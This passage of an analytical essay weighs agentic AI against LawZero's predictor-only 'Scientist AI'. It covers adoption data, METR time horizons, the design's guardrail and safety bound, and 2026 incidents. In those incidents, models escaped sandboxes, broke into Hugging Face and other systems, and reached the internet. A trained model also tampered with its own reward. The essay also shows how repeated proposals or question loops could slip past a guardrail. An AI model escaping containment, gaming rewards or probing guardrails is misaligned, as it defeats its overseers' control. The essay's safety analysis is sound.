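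Companies have been slower to adopt agents. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about their organizations' use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organizations with revenue of at least \$1 billion, 40 percent said they were scaling agents in at least one department, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Chatbots, which leave the action to people, remain more common. About 47 percent of respondents said their organizations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20 percent for agents.

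Only 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, compared with 39 percent in the previous year's survey, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025). Altman's forecast for 2025 therefore looks premature.

This is weaker evidence against agents than it seems, because the 37 percent covers organizations of every size and every use of AI. Large organizations gave 595 of the 1,630 answers about agents, so a 13-point rise among them is less than 5 points of the whole sample. Even if every organization behind that rise had begun to report an effect on earnings for the first time, the overall share would have risen by no more than that, and chance alone can move the result of a survey this size by 2 or 3 points.

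Tinkoff and colleagues also report signs that coding agents are replacing software purchases: nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with these agents. But about a fifth said running costs were limiting their use of AI. The share who in 2025 had expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce was about twice the share who reported a reduction a year later.

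The heaviest users of agents are their developers. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher used \$2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at customer prices, 62 percent more than in September. The median researcher also said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. That is a striking answer, even though the researchers work for the company that makes the agents and don't pay for them.

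### How long agents can work without a person

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something close to what Gwern was asking about. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge any single step requires. The horizon is therefore a useful indicator of how far a model can get as an agent, beyond what it knows.

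METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early March, and that she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

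A 50 percent success rate is a poor standard for deciding that a model can work without a supervisor. METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists the task lengths for both rates.

| Model | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4.9 hours | about 49 minutes |
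| GPT-5.2 | about 5.9 hours | about 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes |

From the first model to the last, Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 percent horizon grew by less than half. If the curve through Opus 4.6's two horizons continued in the same way, the model would succeed 95 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about five minutes.

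That last figure is rough, because METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, whereas a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

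Agents do worse at real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25 percent of attempts to write code for running models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Projections from benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. METR expected some gap, since an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, but a tenfold difference would still leave a factor of 3 or 4 unexplained.

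At these success rates, it is worth having a person check the agent's work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time, and checking its work takes 30 minutes. If she redoes every failure herself, she spends an average of 30 minutes plus 54 percent of 180 minutes, or about 127 minutes, which saves her less than a third of her time. Without the check, more than half of the results she relied on would be wrong. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

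If the agent succeeded 95 percent of the time, her total would fall to 39 minutes, 30 of them spent checking. She would then be the bottleneck in Gwern's sense, and her employer would have a strong reason to ask whether the check was worth it. So far, agents' errors seem to have done more than law or caution to keep people checking their work, apart from the pauses of 2026, when developers held back their own agents after security incidents. If so, the demand for human approval will shrink as agents become more reliable.

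### Whether acting has made AI more intelligent

The best evidence for the intelligence half of Gwern's argument comes from AI that helps to build AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, though human researchers remained in control.

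Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By Amdahl's law, if 52 percent of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest were unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast. In that case, even infinitely fast agents would have only about doubled the pace, as in Gwern's trading example. But METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, and the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so a simpler explanation is that staff overestimated their gains.

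Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, so it is unclear how much was due to AI.

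Even if METR's estimate is right, it supports only one part of Gwern's claim, that a developer with good agents builds better models sooner. Those agents could also help build a better pure predictor, so a developer could use agents internally and sell a system without a planner. The developer would be at a disadvantage only if it refused to use agents at all.

Training models to act has also helped more in some fields than in others. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing. A developer that uses 1 percent of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by spending 9 percent more overall, but if the share is already half, the same increase multiplies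 total spending by 5.5.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, so the predicted slowdown hadn't clearly arrived. But models did much worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These tasks lack the quick check on answers that reinforcement learning needs.

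As of December 2026, the record supports Gwern's economic argument better than his argument about intelligence. Developers now build agents by default, large companies are adopting them, and people stay involved mainly where agents make too many mistakes. On intelligence, the evidence is that practice at acting makes models better at tasks with checkable answers, and that agents probably speed up research. Neither result shows that a system has to act to predict well. The direct test would be to give a base model and an agent built from it the same questions about future events, with the same computing budget, and compare their forecasts.

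## Scientist AI: the case for building only the predictor

Gwern predicted that developers would build agents, and most have. Some researchers still want to build the predictor alone, because they think people could lose control of an agent more capable than themselves. The most detailed plan comes from Yoshua Bengio, who directs research at the nonprofit LawZero. LawZero wants to build *Scientist AI*, a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no preference about the effects of its estimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains the motives and general design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that training such a system is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

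### The three pillars of agency

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

- *Affordances*: a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent she is.
- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developer makes errors on one class count double.

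"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to escape human control, so removing any one would remove most of the danger. It proposes Scientist AI, which would be highly intelligent but have no goals and do nothing except report probabilities. Its builder would therefore not let it carry out actions or search over them, and would not train it with rewards for the consequences of its outputs.

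In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps without intending to. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, have ordinary code carry out the answers, and include the results in the next question. This combines an action query with a scaffold, and it already works with language models. Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of Scientist AI screen questions and answers for harm, but they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. They also suggest that people might one day need a safe superintelligent agent for defence, in case a hostile group turns a predictor into a dangerous one.

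The Scientist AI paper claims that the predictor would have no goals of its own, which Tallinn doubted about the prediction function in Karnofsky's sketch. The paper doesn't claim that leaving out the planner would stop other people from adding one.

### Learning from people without imitating them

A language model that imitates people can also pick up their goals, even if no user asks for them. Developers then usually fine-tune it to give answers that people approve of, which rewards flattery. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the result *implicit agency*, goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and may not show in the system's answers.

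A model trained to imitate people also repeats their mistakes. In LawZero's overview *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained to continue that text will repeat them, and every further copy makes the problem worse.

The proposed remedy is *contextualization*, which rewrites the training data so that each record is true. Measurements, proven theorems and program outputs become factual statements. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record of what a source said and when.

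| Raw data | What the record says | What remains to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello!" | A named person said "Hello!" | Why he said it |
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" | The Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025 | Whether the Earth does so |
| A thermometer reading of 21 degrees | The thermometer read 21 degrees | What made it that warm |

A predictor trained on such records has to explain why people said what they said. Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. If half of such drugs work, and companies make this announcement for 95 percent of the drugs that work and 80 percent of those that don't, the announcement raises the probability that the new one works from 50 to only 54 percent, though a model that imitates press releases will write that it works. A successful independent trial, which might occur for 90 percent of working drugs and 5 percent of the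 others, would raise the probability from 50 to 95 percent.

Most data outside the sciences are things people have said or written, so the predictor might learn only what people say about a drug, for example, and never separately estimate whether it works. To prevent this, the design includes an *Explainer*, a second model that proposes possible causes of each piece of data. Whenever somebody has claimed that a drug works, the Explainer must include "the drug works" among those causes, and the predictor must give that statement a probability. A user can then ask whether the drug works, rather than what people would say about it.

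### The Bayesian target

Training aims at one correct answer to each question. With $D_n$ for the $n$ records in the data, the target probability of a statement $y$ in a context $x$ is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ is the *prior*, which gives a starting probability to every possible causal model of the world, with simpler models more probable. $P_n$ is the *posterior*, the prior updated on all the data. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it averages over every explanation that fits the evidence, but its explanations are causal models, so they can also forecast the effects of an action.

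This helps with a case like the hospital that gave its drug mostly to mildly ill patients. A Bayesian predictor with only the treatment and recovery records would consider two explanations, that the drug works and that doctors chose healthier patients. Suppose it gave each a probability of one half. If the drug works as well as the raw figures suggest, treating everyone would cure 84 percent, compared with 45.5 percent with no treatment. If doctors' choices explain the difference, the true figures are 60 and 67.5 percent. The predictor would therefore report 72 percent with the drug and 56.5 percent without it. Those figures accurately reflect the evidence, but a planner that relied on them would still choose the wrong treatment, and would do better to run a trial first.

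In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define honesty as reporting the posterior without any strategy, even where the posterior is wrong. They require a training objective that is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question. With more computing, the predictor should then get closer to the posterior, so accuracy and honesty would improve together. By contrast, in experiments they cited in 2025, ordinary language models became more prone to deception as developers used more computing.

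### Training that ignores consequences

Under consequence-invariant training, the developer fixes the data before training starts and never rewards, ranks or selects a version of the predictor based on the effects of its answers. The developer may still train it to predict consequences, such as what would happen if a central bank published a certain forecast, but may not keep a version because its forecasts calmed the markets.

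This rule even forbids the usual A/B test, in which a software company gives two versions to different customers for a month and keeps the one whose users were happier or made more money, because that selects a predictor by its effects. The company may record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run, but only as evidence for the predictor to explain.

The rule alone would allow training like R1-Zero's, but the Bayesian target excludes it because R1-Zero learned to write whatever led to a right answer rather than to report probabilities.

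Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a symmetry. If two futures were equally likely to begin with, swapping them should make no difference to the training. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at each turn, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor with a hidden goal of bringing the marker to +5 would push it right from below +5 and left from above. Left and right are otherwise alike, so a predictor that respects the symmetry must pull toward −5 as strongly as toward +5, and it can't steer to either one alone. But it could still keep pulling the marker back to 0, since that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that it is difficult to check from a system's answers whether its training had the symmetry.

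### The guardrail

Even an honest answer can do harm, so the design doesn't release every answer. The designers describe a harmful event in words, and the predictor estimates its probability twice, once assuming the system releases the answer and once assuming it withholds it. The *guardrail* then compares the two estimates on the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold.

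Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of a disaster from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the log-odds rise by 0.69 and the guardrail withholds the answer. If the chance would go from 10 to 15 percent, the log-odds rise by only 0.46 and the guardrail releases the answer, though it adds 50 times as much risk. The log-odds scale is well suited to rare catastrophes, but designers need a much lower threshold when the danger is already high.

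Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of disaster by 0.1, every one would pass, but together they could multiply the odds by about 22,000, taking a risk of one in a million to about 2 percent. The safety argument must therefore also assume that even a perfectly honest predictor stays within a limit on total added risk over the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues say that designers would have to check this for each use.

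LawZero also wants to use the guardrail on other companies' agents. An agent would submit each proposed action, and Scientist AI would estimate the harm under every plausible reading of the safety rules. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a customer's old emails, and the rule forbids destroying valuable data. If the emails count as valuable under any plausible reading, the guardrail can block the deletion or refer it to a person. This approach doesn't require anyone to give up agents. It only requires that Scientist AI be good at predicting what they would do and that the companies running them keep it switched on.

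### A bound on dangerous predictors

The central theorem in the 2026 paper concerns errors made during training. A network starts with random parameters and, with enough computing, ends near the posterior. In between, it makes many errors, which might by chance combine so that the guardrail repeatedly passes answers that lead to a disaster. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers.

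They sort predictors by their training loss, which measures how far each is from the posterior, into narrow bands. Then

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$, the enrichment factor, is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

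| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Enrichment | Dangerous after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor forecasts | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Fair forecasts | 1 in 100 million | 50 | 1 in 2 million |
| Good forecasts | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

The largest fraction before training is 1 in 10 million and the largest enrichment is 1,000, so the bound is 1 in 10,000. This bound is ten times higher than the worst figure in the last column because it combines the worst values from different bands. If training had enriched dangerous predictors by a factor of 10 million in some band, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

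The proof takes only a few lines, and the main question is whether the two factors are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious disaster needs many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, each over 100 important turns of conversation, while the guardrail misses the danger every time. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

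Bengio and colleagues present this as a rough picture, since it assumes that errors are independent and the theorem doesn't. The assumption matters a great deal, because a predictor that had wrongly learned that agreeing with distressed people is harmless would make most of those 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in 1,000 had that misconception, the dangerous fraction would be closer to one in 1,000. The defence is that a false belief should conflict with other evidence and so raise the loss. But they accept that their estimate would fail if the harmful errors barely affected the loss.

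For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they argue that training never receives a signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less enrichment than in reinforcement learning, where a reward can favour deception directly. But the argument doesn't put a number on $C_{\text{bad}}$, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. Readers who doubt that the factors are small can still use a weaker result, which is that with unlimited computing the predictor would match the posterior and so be as safe as the posterior is.

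### What the safety argument leaves out

The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude several other dangers:

- people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm
- the safety of agents built on the predictor
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing
- questions written to trick the system, and training data chosen to bias it
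- several Scientist AIs interacting with one another

The case for using the predictor as a guardrail leaves out honest mistakes, which may be a serious omission. If the training data contain nothing that points to a new kind of danger, the posterior will give it a low probability, and even an honest guardrail will let it through.

Most of the objection to predictor-only design concerns the first two exclusions. The theorem therefore makes it less likely that a predictor would become an agent on its own, but it doesn't address what happens when somebody adds a planner.

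### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The 2026 paper also answers anticipated objections, including performative prediction, the problem that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing this month if people think it is sound, but 90 percent if a trusted system announces that it will probably fail, because depositors would withdraw their money. Either forecast would be correct once published, so a predictor free to choose between them could largely determine whether the bank fails.

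The design takes this choice away from the predictor, which only answers questions of the form "if the published forecast were $q$, how likely would failure be?" A forecast is consistent if

$$q = Q\bigl(y \mid x, \text{do}(\text{publish } q)\bigr)$$

where $Q$ is the predictor and "do" marks an action whose effects the predictor must take into account. Ordinary code then picks among the consistent forecasts by a rule that people can read, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted risk of harm.

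Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is above 50 percent, which lowers the true chance to 10 percent. Otherwise, the true chance is 80 percent. The code would have to publish the number with the smallest error, 50 percent, and be wrong by 30 percentage points.

This answer keeps the predictor from acquiring a motive, but the code that picks the safer forecast for the bank compares actions by their results, so it is a small planner, though its goal is visible. LawZero's other publications try to avoid even that. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. This gives 5 percent for the bank, but that may be badly wrong about the world in which people do see it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the forecast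 that commits to least about the future. They also say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

### Whether it would be accurate and competitive

Critics could also doubt the predictor's accuracy, since nobody can compute the posterior exactly and the data are finite and sometimes misleading. Bengio and colleagues reply that their guarantees hold only with enough data and computing power, and that until then the system should allow wide margins for error and decline to answer when it is very unsure. They also assume that the distinction between facts and claims, which the predictor learns mostly from science and mathematics, will carry over to subjects such as politics, where the records contain few direct observations. They say experiments must test this assumption.

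The objection about competitiveness, which is close to Gwern's, is that a system that can't run experiments or look things up may lose to one that can. Bengio and colleagues reply that another part of the system can act so the predictor doesn't have to. Ordinary code can search a database or run a simulation and give the results to the predictor as new information. But the developer must not train the predictor by having it act and rewarding the results.

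The 2025 paper describes how this could work for research. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and a chemist can run one of two experiments. The first would give the same result under either theory, so it wouldn't help her decide between them. The second would give a positive result 90 percent of the time under theory A and 10 percent of the time under theory B, so it would provide about 0.53 bits of information, a little over half of what she needs to be certain. A program can use the predictor's probabilities to make this calculation for thousands of possible experiments, then propose the most informative ones for people to carry out. This gives a system without goals much of the ability to choose its own data, which Gwern thought it would lack.

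It does less to address his economic argument. If people carry out each experiment, they are still the slowest step, and if code does, the whole system is an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the overall system may be agentic even if the predictor is not, and write that the code around the predictor could call on an untrusted agent for ideas and use Scientist AI to check them.

The defence has therefore shifted from its 2025 emphasis on building an AI without agency, although the plan already included a guardrail for other people's agents. By 2026 the emphasis was on keeping any goals in code that people can inspect and having a neutral predictor check the actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, lists agentic extensions among LawZero's current research directions.

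### Whether audited code answers the objection

A developer who wants to build a safe agent can read the goal in its code, limit its actions and check that the guardrail runs before each one. Nobody can read the goals of a model that learned to act through reinforcement learning that way. If a planner is going to be added anyway, an agent made from a disinterested predictor and a readable planner may well be safer than such a model, since it has only the goal that somebody gave it.

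But the objection concerns people who don't want an audit and can avoid it by using another scaffold, just as they can avoid OpenDev's safety checks. Fornasiere and colleagues come closest to an answer. They say access must be restricted and regulated, and are optimistic that two constraints may then be enough to make a public version safe. Users could ask only in "fact mode", meaning they could ask whether something is true but not what somebody would say. They also could not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a certain drug.

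Those constraints would block a simple way to use a Scientist AI as an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate Scientist AI must contain everything needed to predict the next word of a text. A user could ask for the probability that the next token in an expert's plan comes from the first half of the vocabulary, pick the first half with that probability and the second half otherwise, and repeat the process with the chosen half. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this would take about 16 questions per token, or 16,000 for a plan of 1,000 tokens. The constraints rule out these questions because they all concern what a person would write.

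Bans on questions about agents wouldn't stop a user from asking about one possible action after another and choosing the best. A chemist can ask whether heating a mixture to 60 degrees would yield more than 90 percent of the product she wants, then ask about 61 degrees, and so on up to 100. Each question is factual and none mentions an agent, but the 41 questions and a line of code that keeps the best answer together act as a planner. A stricter ban on questions involving people's behaviour would catch more of these loops in business and politics. But it would also rule out many of the uses LawZero intends for the system, including one of its own examples, predicting whether a new policy would reduce carbon emissions.

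A user could also have an open-weight language model propose 10,000 plans and use Scientist AI to estimate the probability that each one works. Scientist AI would then be the scorer, which is the scarce part of best-of-n sampling. If one plan in 100 works, and a checker passes all the good plans but only 0.1 percent of the bad ones, a plan that passes has a 91 percent chance of working. With the checker that let through 5 percent of the bad plans, the chance was 17 percent. A calibrated predictor that can judge plans on any subject would be an unusually good scorer, so it could make other people's planners much better.

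The remaining safeguards are the filter that refuses harmful questions and the developer's control over who can use the system. LawZero doesn't object to a chemist planning her experiments with the predictor, but the filter has to detect when a series of harmless-looking questions would together help someone build a weapon. The filter can take earlier questions into account, but a person could hide the connection by spreading them over several accounts, and the safety argument excludes deliberate misuse. Anyone with a copy of the predictor's parameters could turn the filter off.

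A planner also creates a danger that the bound doesn't cover. The theorem limits how often training produces a predictor whose errors line up with a disaster. But a planner that searches through many actions can make them line up even when training didn't, by choosing actions whose harm the predictor underestimates. As in best-of-n sampling, the risk grows with the number of attempts. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 100, and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 100 versions of a harmful action has a 63 percent chance of getting one through. Shutting the agent down after three refusals would lower this to about 3 percent, as long as the agent can't predict what the guardrail will miss. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the leading developers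 of agents.

### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero's publications up to July 2026 describe a design, not a working system. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and much remained to be done. The July version of the formal paper contains definitions, proofs and requirements, but reports no trained predictor or experiments. It lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete method for achieving it, and it explicitly leaves the design of a version that uses tools outside its scope.

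In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to build on published methods for training a network to produce explanations in proportion to their probability. Researchers had already applied these methods to language models on a smaller scale. In the short term, the group planned to fine-tune an existing language model to serve as a guardrail. That would be much quicker than training a Scientist AI, but the model would keep whatever it had learned from imitating people.

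The full design starts from random parameters for that reason, so a company couldn't convert a language model it had already trained. It would have to rewrite its data, pay for pretraining again, and run an Explainer at every stage. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but they suggest a cheaper experiment in which a developer fine-tunes an ordinary language model on contextualized data and checks whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

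They propose several other tests. Researchers could ask the same question in fact mode and as a question about what people say, to see whether the predictor distinguishes the two, or reword a question to see whether the probability changes. To test the safety bound, they could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with about the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because if one in 10 million were dangerous, a laboratory could not train nearly enough predictors to expect to find one.

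## Developers that withheld tools from their own models in 2026

Scientist AI is still a design, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a weaker restraint on their existing models. After some of those models acted outside their instructions, the two companies temporarily withheld tools, internet access or further training from them. They did this voluntarily, despite the commercial pressure that Gwern described.

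These developers withheld tools but did not remove the models' ability to plan. The models had learned to act through reinforcement learning, and that skill stays in their parameters when a developer takes away a tool such as a browser. The developer can restore the browser by changing a setting, but would need a training run to give a base model the same skill. The pauses therefore show whether a company will temporarily give up some of its agents' abilities, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would sell a system that can't plan.

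### OpenAI withdraws a model from its own staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that OpenAI trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was giving staff limited, monitored access to it. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to post some results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a gap in its isolated environment, then posted the results on a public website, as the benchmark's rules specified.

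OpenAI withdrew access to the model. The post doesn't give the length or cost of the pause, but OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before 20 July. A monitor now reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt it, because steps that look acceptable individually may together break a rule. Scientist AI's filter has the same difficulty with a series of questions that each look harmless.

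OpenAI also found that its models remembered their instructions less well in long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. After the pause, people could therefore leave the agent unsupervised for longer.

### The August pause

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. OpenAI had switched off the agents' usual safeguards for the test. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next flagship, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

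OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes three restrictions:

- *Tools.* Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the other workloads one by one.
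- *Training for release.* It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- *The largest run.* It held back its biggest planned run of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it restarted on 28 August.

After the two weeks, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations under stricter controls but kept the largest run on hold. The ban on tools applied to research clusters, so it did not affect the agents that customers paid for.

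OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. The only figure it published is for monitoring, which takes about 20 percent as much computing as the model use it checks. If half of a developer's computing went to model use of this kind, monitoring would add 10 percent to the total, or about 36 days of normal computing over a year. That is longer than the August and September training pauses combined, so the remaining safeguards may take up more computing than the pauses did. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that the company would meet higher safety standards even if that slowed it down, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

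OpenAI also delayed Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyberattack risks. On 1 September OpenAI said that it would release Astra soon and limit the most advanced security abilities to a group of testers. By 11 September, five weeks after OpenAI announced the delay, demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its \$200 plan, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

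### Anthropic's pause, and where the behaviour came from

Anthropic's models had also reached real computer systems during security tests, in one set of cases because someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the date of the post, but some environments were still awaiting human review. The post doesn't say how much these measures cost.

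In April, before these incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. In a separate effort that spring to strengthen its security, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic's post dates the transfer to the spring and says that most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer as part of the response to the summer's incidents.

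The same post reports an experiment on why models behave this way. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its environment, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic sells behaved as badly. Anthropic thinks that flaws of this kind, which its checks had missed, may partly explain the real incidents, but it hasn't established that.

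If so, taking tools away from such a model removes the opportunity but leaves the tendency, which fits Bengio's diagnosis that current training gives models goals nobody chose. Anthropic's remedy is to fix the training, and OpenAI reports progress with a similar approach. OpenAI built a test with tempting shortcuts, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its safeguards, went for the shortcuts in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test after the event and around one known failure, so a perfect score is weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

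### The September pause, and how it ended

OpenAI had already removed live internet access from the training of its leading models and built an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages and applications, for them to practise on, according to a company statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). On 20 September, a research model in training found a configuration error and used it to get out of the offline world and gain limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that, shortly before the pause in training became public, news had emerged that OpenAI's agents had overstepped their tasks on US government websites.

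OpenAI's pause was broader this time. By 25 September it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, along with any internal use that involved tools. The pause lasted 11 days. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

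While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for ways out of the training environments. After July, it had cut most outside connections but kept a few for routine services such as logging and identity checks. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

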